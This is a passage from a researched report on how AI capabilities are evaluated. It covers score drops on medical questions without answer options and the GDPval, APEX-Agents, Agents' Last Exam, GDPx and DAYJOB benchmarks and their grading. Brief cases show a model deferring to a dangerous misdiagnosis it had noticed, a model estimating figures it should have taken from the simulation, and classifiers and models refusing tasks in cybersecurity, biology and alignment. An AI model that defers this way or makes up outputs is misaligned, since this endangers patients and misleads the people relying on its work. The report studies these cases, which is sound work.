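| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | −40.0 |
| Average of twelve | 82.3% | 50.9% | −31.3 |

The two MedGemma models, which Google specialised for medicine, lost the most. MedGemma 27B scored slightly higher than Mistral Large 3 with the options and almost 9 points lower without them. Drops of this size aren't unusual. In *It is Too Many Options* (2025), three older models lost an average of 39 points on medical questions. When Yao, Huang and colleagues removed the options from MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, GPT-4o's score fell from 63.8% to 40.8% (*MMReason*, 2025).

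### How much of the drop is guessing?

Suppose a model can answer a share c of the questions unaided, and picks at random from k options on the rest. Its expected multiple-choice score is:

observed = c + (1 − c)/k

With c = 0.509 and k = 4, this gives 0.509 + 0.491/4 = 0.632, or about 63%. Random guessing accounts for about 12 of the 31 points and leaves 19 unexplained. To reach 82.3%, the models would have to pick the right option on about 64% of the questions they couldn't answer unaided. Even if they always narrowed those questions to two options and guessed between them, they would score only about 75%.

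The same formula is also relevant to another of the medical results. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers. The larger models led by 10.1 points when the answer options were shown and by 13.4 points when they weren't. The researchers concluded that multiple choice understates the gap between small and large models.

Guessing alone would have this effect. The weaker model guesses on more questions, so with four options any gap in c shrinks by a quarter, which would reduce 13.4 points to 10.1. The match may be partly luck, since the formula underestimates both groups' scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal also note that the gap doesn't widen when measured in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Based on the group averages, the larger models' odds were about 2.0 times the smaller models' with the options and 1.7 times without. The wider gap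 in points is therefore weak evidence that small models depend more on the options.

### Explanations for the rest

Partial knowledge probably accounts for some of the remaining 19 points. A model may recognise an answer it couldn't produce, or know enough to eliminate the others. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) looked at questions that models had answered wrongly. When models marked several options as plausible, the right one was among them at least 78.9% of the time. Replacing the wrong option a model had chosen with meaningless characters led the model to switch to the right answer in 31% to 58% of cases, so a multiple-choice score depends partly on how tempting the wrong options are.

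Medical educators use the term "cueing" for the help that students get from seeing the answer options, and they disagree about how much it matters. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* cites Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, who concluded that the format has less effect on what an exam measures than people tend to think. It also cites Sam and colleagues, who argue that practice at ruling out wrong options raises exam marks without making students better at diagnosis.

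Some questions can't be answered fairly without their options, and Nananukul and Kejriwal did not filter these out. One MedMCQA item reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", but many statements about that tooth are true. Another asks for a tool used in gene editing, and the key is CRISPR. An answer of TALENs, which are also a gene-editing tool, would not match the key. A model can therefore lose points on such questions even when it has the knowledge they test.

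In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) used automatic filters to select exam questions that could be answered from their text alone. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 63.1% on these without options, compared with 75.1% on the full exams with five options. That 12-point gap is much smaller than the 31-point gap in the other medical comparison, although the two Polish scores cover different sets of questions. The filters were also imperfect, since medical experts marked the question as invalid in 167 of the 1,200 cases they reviewed.

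The grader could also be too strict. The grader in Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which had the reference answer. It accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. A veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections. This is fairly good evidence that the grader applied the reference answers properly, but the sample was small and the reviewer could see those answers.

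Lasik and colleagues found that their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was more lenient than doctors: it accepted 270 of 743 answers, while the doctors accepted 220. A senior physician reviewed 74 disagreements. Some answers fitted a valid reading of the question, but not the one the original options implied. Others were on the right subject but less specific than the answer key. Unclear questions therefore seem a more likely cause of lost marks than a harsh judge.

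Another possible cause is that the models reasoned less without the answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal's token counts, which include the prompts, come to about 2,200 per question with the options and 700 without. Qwen 3.5 9B went from about 5,700 tokens to 530 and lost 36.8 points. But Qwen 3.7 Plus used only about a quarter fewer tokens and still lost 28.9 points, so less reasoning can't be the main explanation for every model. In addition, Sprague and colleagues found that writing out reasoning steps adds little outside mathematics and logic.

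### Can models reconstruct the questions?

High scores with the options could also come from memorization, because the medical questions are public. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by showing each model only the options and asking it to write the question. The judge then decided whether the new question tested the same thing as the original. The success rate ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

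Models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with the options and 14.5 without. This gap may reflect medical knowledge rather than memorisation, because a model that knows medicine well can often work out what four diagnoses or drugs have in common. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 each examined 120 successful reconstructions. Both rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original question.

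In another check, the researchers gave models the first half of a question and asked them to complete it. Naming the benchmark in the prompt didn't bring the completions closer to the original on average. Accuracy with the answer options was still 81.0% on the questions models couldn't reconstruct. Memory of the questions' wording therefore explains little of the score, though a model could remember which of the four options is right without being able to write out the question.

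### How reasoning models use the options

Reasoning models can reason about the answer options instead of just picking the most familiar one. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they never saw them. OpenAI's o3 must have gained less, because it already scored 77.3% without options.

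Raman and colleagues measure what they call "exploitation" as the multiple-choice score minus the score that the guessing formula predicts. For the medical averages above, this would be the unexplained 19 points. The term implies that the whole remainder comes from using the options, but some of it may come from grading, because the program that compared the free answers with the key could miss a correct answer in an unexpected form.

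A better test has the model reason without the options, then shows them and asks for a letter immediately. In this test, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well models answered without options. Most reasoning models can't be tested this way because they start reasoning again when they see the options, but testers can switch reasoning off in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Almost every model in this comparison did better when it could reason with the options in view, even after correcting for what it could get from the options alone. The Qwen3 models benefited more than any of the non-reasoning models.

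Part of the reason may be that the options help a model catch its own mistakes. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models usually try to solve a multiple-choice question without using the options first. If their result isn't on the list, they try again or check the options one by one. A model that makes the same mistake on an open question has no list to show that its result is wrong. Choosing the option nearest to a wrong result was less important. Raman and colleagues saw this in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

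Replacing the right answer with "no other option is correct" in some questions removes much of the help that models get from the answer options. When Raman and colleagues made this change to a quarter of the four-option questions, most models' scores fell, by 2 to 15 points. DeepSeek R1 70B recognised that the right answer was missing in only 58% of the changed questions.

Adding distractors is a less reliable remedy. Raman and colleagues found that, relative to chance, reasoning models could exploit MMLU-Pro's options more easily than ordinary models could exploit MMLU's. If a model can calculate the answer, extra options may make little difference. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025), GPT-4o did about equally well on 300 grade-school mathematics problems with 5 options and with 11.

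### Option order and sample answers

Scores can also depend on details unrelated to the subject being tested. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites experiments in which models were very sensitive to the order of the options, and even to a space at the end of the question. Some models favour a particular letter, such as A, whatever text follows it, and others favour a position in the list. If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, such a preference may hardly change the average score, but it changes which questions a model gets right. Testers can reduce the effect by asking each question several times with the options reordered.

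The instructions can also bias a model toward a particular answer. An earlier version of the Polish medical benchmark included a sample answer to show the required format, and Lasik and colleagues found that models tended to repeat it. After they removed the sample and, where possible, restricted the output to valid answers, the average score of the medical model Meditron3-70B rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. Its old score was below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so it was a poor measure of the model's medical knowledge. Qwen3.5-122B changed by less than a point. The Polish model PLLuM-70B rose from 39.4% to 57.1% and overtook another Polish model, Bielik-11B, which rose from 55.0% to 55.8%.

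## What do current broad evaluations ask models to do?

Even without multiple-choice options, an exam question contains most of the information the model needs, and the answer is a few words or a number. In a broad capability evaluation, the model may have to find the relevant facts among dozens of files, carry figures from one step to the next, operate specialist software, and produce a usable spreadsheet or slide deck. GDPval, APEX-Agents, Agents' Last Exam and GDPx, all released between September 2025 and November 2026, test these abilities to different degrees. Their designers disagree about which kinds of work to test, and the choice can change which model ranks first.

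### GDPval: finished work against a professional's

To choose GDPval's occupations, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, they selected up to five occupations with the largest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. To identify computer-based occupations, they had GPT-4o label every task listed for each job in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with more weight on frequent and important tasks. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

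People from those occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote the tasks from their own work, and at least three reviewers checked each one. The median public task would take a professional about five hours, and the longest would take 100. A lead industrial engineer described redesign tasks that came with detailed, measured drawings and required the designer to consider visibility and walking distance. Two good engineers could produce different layouts for such a task, so a grader can't just compare the result with an answer key.

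For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, experts compare the model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. For the main results, every model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts may have guessed where some of the work came from, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

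To measure how far experts agreed, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value H: 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts who graded the same work,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time on average, compared with 50% if they had chosen between the deliverables at random. Their verdicts are therefore informative but also reflect a lot of individual taste. One expert's preference is weak evidence about a single piece of work, but averaging over 1,980 comparisons gives a much steadier result. An automated grader that OpenAI trained on this kind of comparison agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

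Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the first seven models. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Among OpenAI's own models, the win rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. The ranking reflects differences between products as well as models, because OpenAI ran Claude through Claude's ordinary user interface, with its file-creation feature, and gave its own models web search and a code interpreter.

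Which model did best also depended on the file type. Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, where its layout and formatting helped, and GPT-5 did best on plain text. GPT-5 was also better at following instructions and calculating correctly. File type can't explain the whole difference, since occupations that produce plain text involve different work from those that produce slides.

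GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then wrote a general prompt that told it to convert its pages to images and look at them before submitting. With this prompt, GPT-5 inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and its win rate rose by 5 points. Some of the original losses therefore came from a failure to check its work rather than a lack of professional knowledge.

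Work that lost a comparison was sometimes still usable. Other experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losses and judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's in nearly half of their ratings, and better in 23%. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings; about 3% of all ratings were catastrophic, a category that includes errors such as a wrong diagnosis.

GPT-5's results depended heavily on how much detail was in the prompt, as well as on reasoning effort. In an experiment on an earlier version of the tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled most with working out the missing context. Win rates were highest for tasks that take a professional less than two hours,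 and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Patwardhan and colleagues used the win rates to estimate how much time a model could save. Suppose a professional asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R the review time, w the win rate and H now the time the professional would need alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 0.39, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The professional works 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. Ignoring review and repair, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which lost more often, the professional would be slower than without a model. The formula is harsh in treating every losing draft as worthless and generous in leaving out the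 cost of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* now ranks newer models on the same 220 tasks, giving them access to a command line and a web browser. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the ranking in April 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### APEX-Agents: finding the right material

GDPval gives the model the files it needs, and at least half of the public tasks come with one file or none. In APEX-Agents, which the expert-hiring company Mercor released in January 2026, the model has to search a project folder, which contains 166 files on average. Vidgen and colleagues divided its tasks equally among banking, consulting and law. They also surveyed 227 people in these professions about how they spend their time, and shared the results with the task writers.

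Teams of professionals created realistic folders by acting out each project for five to ten days. In one project, consultants from NorthPoint Strategy Partners prepare a five-year plan for PureLife Wellness, a company that wants to expand abroad. Team members took roles such as partner or analyst, and one person played the customer. They exchanged emails, did research, and drafted spreadsheets, reports and slides. The professionals then wrote tasks that a model could complete only by using the material they had produced.

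In many of the banking tasks, as in the request for a price-earnings ratio, the model has to give a single value, such as an updated profit figure, but it must revise many intermediate values to reach it. Other common tasks are legal research, contract review and sensitivity analysis, which shows how a result changes when its assumptions change. Only 58 of the 480 tasks require the model to create or edit a file, and it answers the rest with a message.

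Much of the work recorded in the logs is looking for things. Over 30,720 runs, the models listed the contents of folders about 164,000 times and called the most popular tools for reading and searching spreadsheets, PDFs, documents and images another 392,000 times. They did these things more than twice as often as they ran code. Searching for longer didn't necessarily help. When the same model both passed and failed a task in different runs, its successful runs took about six fewer steps on average.

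A run passes only if it meets every criterion in the task's rubric. Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0% of its runs and GPT-5.2 passed 23.0%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The two open-weight models scored below 5%. Each model failed every criterion in at least 40% of its runs, although Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on average. The three leading models scored lower on tasks that required a file than on those that required only a message.

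These scores may slightly understate some models' abilities, because contributors could try the tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro while writing them and revise them to make them harder. Those three models then scored between 18.3% and 18.4%, and the two highest-scoring models were not among them. People can do the tasks. Professionals who hadn't seen them attempted 96 from scratch and took 1.37 hours on average. Vidgen and colleagues found minor problems in 10% of this sample and corrected similar ones in the rest of the benchmark. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis's own version of the test too.

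### Agents' Last Exam: working in professional software

The models in APEX-Agents read and edit files through tools that the benchmark supplies. Agents' Last Exam tests models on some of the specialist programs that many professionals use, which have their own menus and file formats. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), led from UC Berkeley, released it in June with help from more than 250 experts. They started from the 1,016 occupations in O*NET, used a language model to screen for work that people can complete on a computer, and grouped what remained into 51 subfields. They added four more for newer kinds of work. The 55 subfields include manufacturing, radiology, animation and robotics.

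Experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks, and engineers turned these into tasks on virtual machines with the necessary software installed. At release there were 1,490 task instances, of which 150 were public, 1,017 were private and 323 were awaiting a final check. Keeping most of them private makes contamination less likely. The instances come from 960 workflows, so they are somewhat less varied than the total suggests. For example, one workflow has 18 instances in which the model must produce the cutting path for a computer-controlled milling machine, each with a different workpiece.

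One task uses Moldex3D, a program that simulates how molten plastic fills a mould. The model receives a file of process settings and a project for a mould with four cavities. It must enter the settings, simulate the filling, packing, cooling and warping of the plastic, and record pressures, clamping force, cycle times, volume and weight. A script then checks whether each figure is within 1% of a hidden solution. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, found the right project and changed the right settings. But it didn't reliably take the results from a completed simulation, and it estimated some of the figures. It scored 0.476 out of 1.

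Another task provides nine chest X-rays. On each, two readers have drawn different boxes around a suspected area of collapsed lung, and the model must decide which box is better. Opus 4.7 completed all three required tables in the correct format, but it looked closely at only a few of the images. For the others, it relied on the boxes' coordinates and rules of thumb. It scored 0.333. The task required the model to open the images, a step that a question describing them in words would have removed.

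Scripts grade about 93% of the workflows, and a model judge helps with the rest, most of which involve images or video. A script often starts with a condition the work must meet to earn any credit. A milling path that would make the machine collide with the workpiece scores zero, however accurate the final shape. Opus 4.7 also scored zero on a task that asked it to turn an orchestral recording into a printed score, a music file and a screenshot. It exported the music file but didn't produce confirmed copies of the other two.

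Sun and colleagues divide the public tasks into three tiers, which overlap slightly. Near-Term contains tasks that current models can partly complete, Full-Spectrum has at least one task from each subfield, and Last-Exam has the hardest tasks. The percentages below count only tasks that earned full credit:

| Harness and model | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | Last-Exam (38 tasks) | All tasks |
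|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.9% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 20.4% |
| Grok CLI with Grok 4.3 | 9.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

A score of 2.6% on the hardest tier means one task out of 38. GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed none of these tasks, although it earned 11.2% of the available credit on average. Sun and colleagues describe this tier as the one on which most systems score 0%, which makes the result less surprising. Still, the same system had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work that a model does by typing commands. GPT-5.5 in Codex also passed only 23.3% of 105 tasks that models can attempt without a graphical desktop, so unfamiliar graphical software isn't the main reason for the gap.

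Most systems also rarely clicked through graphical software, although it was the main tool for 34% of the public tasks. They wrote scripts to do the work instead. A script that produces the right file is a legitimate solution, but scripting becomes a problem when the specialist program does something the script can't. In the mould simulation, for example, the correct figures come from the program's own solver.

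Sun and colleagues conclude that a lack of specialist knowledge is the main obstacle, but their breakdown of Opus 4.7's failures only moderately supports this. Gaps in specialist knowledge account for 25% of the failures, a wrong strategy for 30% and stopping too early for 17%. Language models wrote the case reports and sorted them into these categories, and it is hard to distinguish not knowing a field from choosing a bad strategy in it.

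### GDPx: domains chosen for their value

SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm that covers AI and computer chips, released GDPx at the start of November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, say that GDPval and its derivatives were still the most popular general-purpose tests in announcements of major new models, more than a year after GDPval came out. They consider it badly outdated, because OpenAI designed its tasks before models commonly worked as agents. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 domains, and SemiAnalysis made them with 14 companies that specialise in particular fields. The benchmark's website, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, lists them:

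| Domain | Data partners |
|---|---|
| Chip design | Aria, Arcverex, Ergodex |
| Cybersecurity | Arithmetic |
| Biology | LatchBio |
| Finance | Living Context |
| Law | Chakra |
| Quantitative trading | Third Moment |
| Recursive self-improvement (AI research that improves AI) | Extrapolate |
| Hardware design | Beautiful Machines |
| Materials science | ValenceForge, Emulated |
| Alignment (making AI systems act as intended) | Fleet |
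| Software engineering | Datacurve |

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 10.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. In finance and law, which use all-or-nothing grading by default, almost every model scored zero.

Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the strongest models would solve less than a fifth of the time. Low scores were therefore a design goal, and they don't mean that models can do only 12% of the work in such fields. For example, models from ten months earlier had completed about a quarter of the banking and legal tasks on APEX-Agents. Newer and stronger models scored zero in finance and law on GDPx because its tasks are much harder, even though the domains have similar names.

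A low starting score leaves room to measure progress, and the GDPx leaderboard changed within weeks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported on 26 November that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had dropped from second at launch to fifth, with its score unchanged at 10.9%.

### How the choice of domains changes the verdict

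Kan and colleagues argue that anyone tracking the strongest models should test them in the sectors where they will matter most, rather than in domains chosen by share of GDP or from a list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models repay their high cost, and they say many tasks already can't justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2. GDPx therefore leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

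GDPval's figures lend this argument some support. The benchmark has 30 tasks for each of its 44 occupations, so its tasks are not distributed in proportion to GDP or wages. General and operations managers earn $477 billion a year, about 16% of the total for all 44 occupations, while concierges earn $1.8 billion, or less than 0.1%. Real estate is the largest sector, with 13.8% of GDP, but its five occupations earn only about 2% of the wages and supply 11% of the tasks. A model's average score on GDPval is therefore not an estimate of the share of paid work the model can do.

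Weighting the occupations by wages would correct this without removing any of them. The case for leaving out whole sectors depends on a forecast of where AI revenue will come from, and on what the reader wants to know. Chip design scores are of little use to a property manager who wants help with leases, and a laboratory checking whether its new model is better at advanced research would learn little from how well it writes a concierge's itinerary.

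Domain choice can also reverse a comparison between two models. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro look equally good overall, but they have different strengths:

| Model | Banking | Consulting | Law | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.3% | 12.3% | 15.3% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.8% | 12.4% | 23.9% | 18.4% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tie because the benchmark has the same number of tasks for each profession. With only the banking tasks, GPT-5 would lead by 8.5 points, and with only the legal tasks, Gemini 3 Pro would lead by 8.6.

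The GDPx ranking depends on how one treats refusals. Some companies use safety classifiers, which block requests on dangerous subjects and sometimes stop a model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. In the full ranking at launch, Meta's Muse Wonder Full was fourth with 9.0%, just behind GPT-6 Astra, and was the best model in cybersecurity by a clear margin. When Kan and colleagues removed the three affected domains, Meta's models fell well behind the leaders, and only Gemini 4 Carbon remained close to Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

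Kan and colleagues accept that one could call either ranking correct. A security company that needs a model for its daily work should count a refusal as a failure, because it gets no work from the model either way, but someone who wants to know what a model can do should not. However, leaving out the three domains removes real differences in skill along with the refusals. The late-November version of the shorter ranking also introduced partial credit in finance and law, so the refusals don't account for all of its differences from the main ranking, though OpenAI led both.

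A model's ability is also becoming harder to measure separately from its safety measures. GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker classifiers than GPT-6 Astra, but the model itself refuses some tasks that the classifiers used to block, so switching off the classifiers would no longer be enough to measure how well it can do those tasks.

A test's breadth also depends on the classification used to measure it. Sun and colleagues used a language model to help sort the contents of earlier benchmarks into their own 55 subfields. MMLU covered 26 of them, Humanity's Last Exam 20 and GDPval 16. By this count, the two sets of exam questions are broader than GDPval's professional tasks, but a question about a subject doesn't test whether a model can do the work. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55 subfields because its designers collected tasks to fit the same classification.

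### What the tasks leave out

None of the four suites requires physical work. GDPval includes registered nurses, but only the work they do at a computer, so its results don't measure bedside care. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded from GDPval tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words), personal data, proprietary software or communication between people.

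The bankers, consultants and lawyers whom Vidgen and colleagues surveyed spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs and 28% (33% among consultants) on meetings and other communication. In APEX-Agents, a model can read the emails that colleagues exchanged during the project but can't reply to them, and under its instructions, it must attempt the task without asking for help or clarification. If it finds two conflicting versions of a forecast, it has to choose one, whereas a person would probably ask which to use.

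In GDPval, APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam, the model also receives a single request and works until it submits a result, without anyone changing the deadline, rejecting a draft or adding a requirement. The tests therefore don't measure whether a model would revise the right parts of its work and leave the rest intact. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's public requests as well specified. GPT-5 did worse with shorter prompts, which suggests that it would also do worse with a vaguer client.

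The need for reliable grading rules out some tasks. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of a task they would reject, because a script has nothing to check the result against. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game in a particular program, since a script can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. A model can score well on that task by copying a game accurately, even if it couldn't design a good one.

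## How is open-ended work graded, and how reliable are the grades?

A program can grade an MMLU item by comparing one letter with the answer key, but no key can list every acceptable version of a credit memo or a financial model. Broad evaluations therefore use automatic checks, rubrics and pairwise comparisons. A model judge often applies the rubric or makes the comparison, because expert graders are slow and expensive.

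### Four ways to grade

An automatic check is a script that inspects whatever the model leaves behind. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, use such scripts for 46 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, such as repairing a robot's mapping software. When the model stops, the script looks at files, test results or a simulator's responses and gives each of K subtasks a score r between 0 and 1. The task score is a weighted average:

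R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

The weights w are equal unless the final goal deserves more weight. Most of the credit depends on hidden tests with harder inputs, so a model can't do well by writing code that handles only the visible examples.

A grading script applies the same rule every time, but the rule may be poor. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tests that are too narrow, accepting only one approach, from tests that are too broad, accepting trivially wrong work. A narrow test might require a function with a particular name in a particular file when the instructions mentioned neither.

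With a rubric, the grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is either the share of criteria met or a pass only if all are met. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows how a sensible rubric can fail. For example, a user wants a Total column added to one sheet of a sales workbook and no changes to the other sheets. The rubric requires a column with that label, correct totals, and no modification of other sheets. One model writes formulas and another pastes in the computed numbers. Both get full marks, although the pasted totals won't update when someone corrects a sales figure. A third model restyles a header on another sheet, and its mark depends on whether the grader counts that as a modification.

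Rubrics also miss errors that nobody anticipated. A legal memo can meet every criterion and still contain an invented fact. In its version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, Artificial Analysis therefore also checks each document against the case files and gives no credit for a task if it finds a material fabrication.

In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two pieces of work for the same request, in random order and without the authors' names, and picks the better one. Nobody has to define quality in advance, so the choice can reflect things like clarity that are hard to write criteria for. But the result is only relative, so one of two bad reports still wins, and a hurried grader may miss an error that makes a well-presented report useless. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where people submit their own data and choose between two complete analyses.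 When they gave reasons, they cited completeness in 61% of cases and accuracy in 48.5%.

A model judge can apply a rubric or choose the better of two submissions. It receives the request, the work, and either the criteria or the rival submission, and returns a verdict, usually with reasons. Some judges only read text, while others can open files and recalculate figures. A judge can't correct a bad rubric unless asked to, and it can misread a good one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant with hidden instructions to keep passwords secret and not to mention the rule. The assistant refused to reveal a key but cited the rule. The judge had to check whether the assistant had avoided quoting its hidden instructions, but marked this criterion as met because the assistant had kept the key secret.

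### DAYJOB: a pass only for meeting every criterion

In DAYJOB, the source of the fund accounting task with the mispriced shares, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the task's rubric. The median rubric has 47.5 criteria in healthcare and 57.5 in the public finance tasks. Finley and colleagues estimate that professionals would need an average of 13.6 hours for each of the 50 healthcare tasks and 16.6 hours for each of the 80 finance tasks. The healthcare figure is approximate because task creators chose from ranges such as 5 to 10 hours.

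Some criteria require the model to challenge the request. In one healthcare task, an urgent-care clinician asks for an interpretation of lab results before sending a patient home on prednisone with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless facial weakness. The patient's chart also lists slightly slurred speech and neck pain after moving heavy furniture, which could be signs of a torn artery. The rubric requires the model's note to recommend urgent transfer to a hospital that can treat strokes. In its reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol identified a possible vascular cause, but then wrote, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and concluded that discharge was reasonable.

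On the September 2026 launch leaderboard, 30 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) from 13 developers attempted every task five times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rates, at 24.7% of attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second, at 11.6% in healthcare and 21.5% in finance. The median pass rate was 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance, and ten configurations failed every healthcare attempt.

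### From partial credit to full credit

If a rubric has K criteria and a model meets each with probability p, independently of the others, it meets a share p of the criteria on average but meets all of them with probability pᴷ. With 50 criteria, the chance of meeting all of them is 0.5% at p = 0.90, about 22% at p = 0.97 and about 61% at p = 0.99. Raising the average share of criteria met from 97% to 99% therefore nearly triples the chance of meeting them all.

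DAYJOB's results under looser rules show that real criteria aren't independent. The last column below is calculated for 50 independent criteria, each with a 97.2% chance of success, which reproduces a pass rate of 24%. The other columns give Claude Opus 5.5's actual results.

| Rule for passing | Healthcare | Finance | If criteria were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria met | 24.7% | 23.9% | 24% |
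| At most one missed | 37.8% | 32.9% | 59% |
| At least 90% met | 62.4% | 58.3% | Over 99% |

About four in ten attempts met less than 90% of their criteria. If missed criteria were scattered at random, almost every attempt would have met at least 90%, so the misses are concentrated in particular attempts. This comparison is rough because rubrics differ in length, but that can't explain a gap this large.

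Missed criteria cluster partly because some tasks are harder than others, and partly because one mistake can affect many criteria. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes how an early error carries over into later criteria and multiplies the penalty. In one DAYJOB task, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max had to compare the cost of processing cheques in-house with the cost of outsourcing. It counted electronic payments as printed cheques, so it used a 2025 total of 2,838 cheques instead of 138. Its calculations were consistent with that figure and led it to recommend the more expensive option.

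Unless a model's misses on different criteria are independent of one another, the average share of criteria it meets is a poor guide to how often it passes by meeting all of them. A model that meets 97% of 50 criteria on average could pass 97% of its attempts, if it fails every criterion in the other 3%. It could also pass none, if it always misses one or two. The same work can therefore look close to success or close to failure, depending on which figure the tester reports. In an example from Artificial Analysis, an answer by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to a question about a medical document met 90.9% of the criteria but counted as a failure. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the best model, xAI's Grok 4.5, earned an average of 51% of the available credit. It completed 28.3% of tasks when completion required 95% of the credit, and 19.6% when it required full credit. Li and colleagues found that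 ten of the 17 models earned full credit on no task, although some of these came close several times.

Whether a near miss is useful depends on what is missing. In the fund accounting task, a memo could find the $25.7 million error but let the reports go out once someone had confirmed the price's currency, even if nobody had corrected the accounts. If that were the only one of 20 criteria it missed, the memo would pass at a 95% threshold, though the client could receive wrong reports. It would fail under the strict rule, but so would a memo that handles the error perfectly and overlooks a weakness in the firm's controls. DAYJOB doesn't weight criteria by importance, so neither threshold separates the two memos.

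### How GDPval-AA turns comparisons into a rating

In the original GDPval, experts graded a model's work by comparing it with a professional's. GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version, uses models as judges and compares models only with one another.

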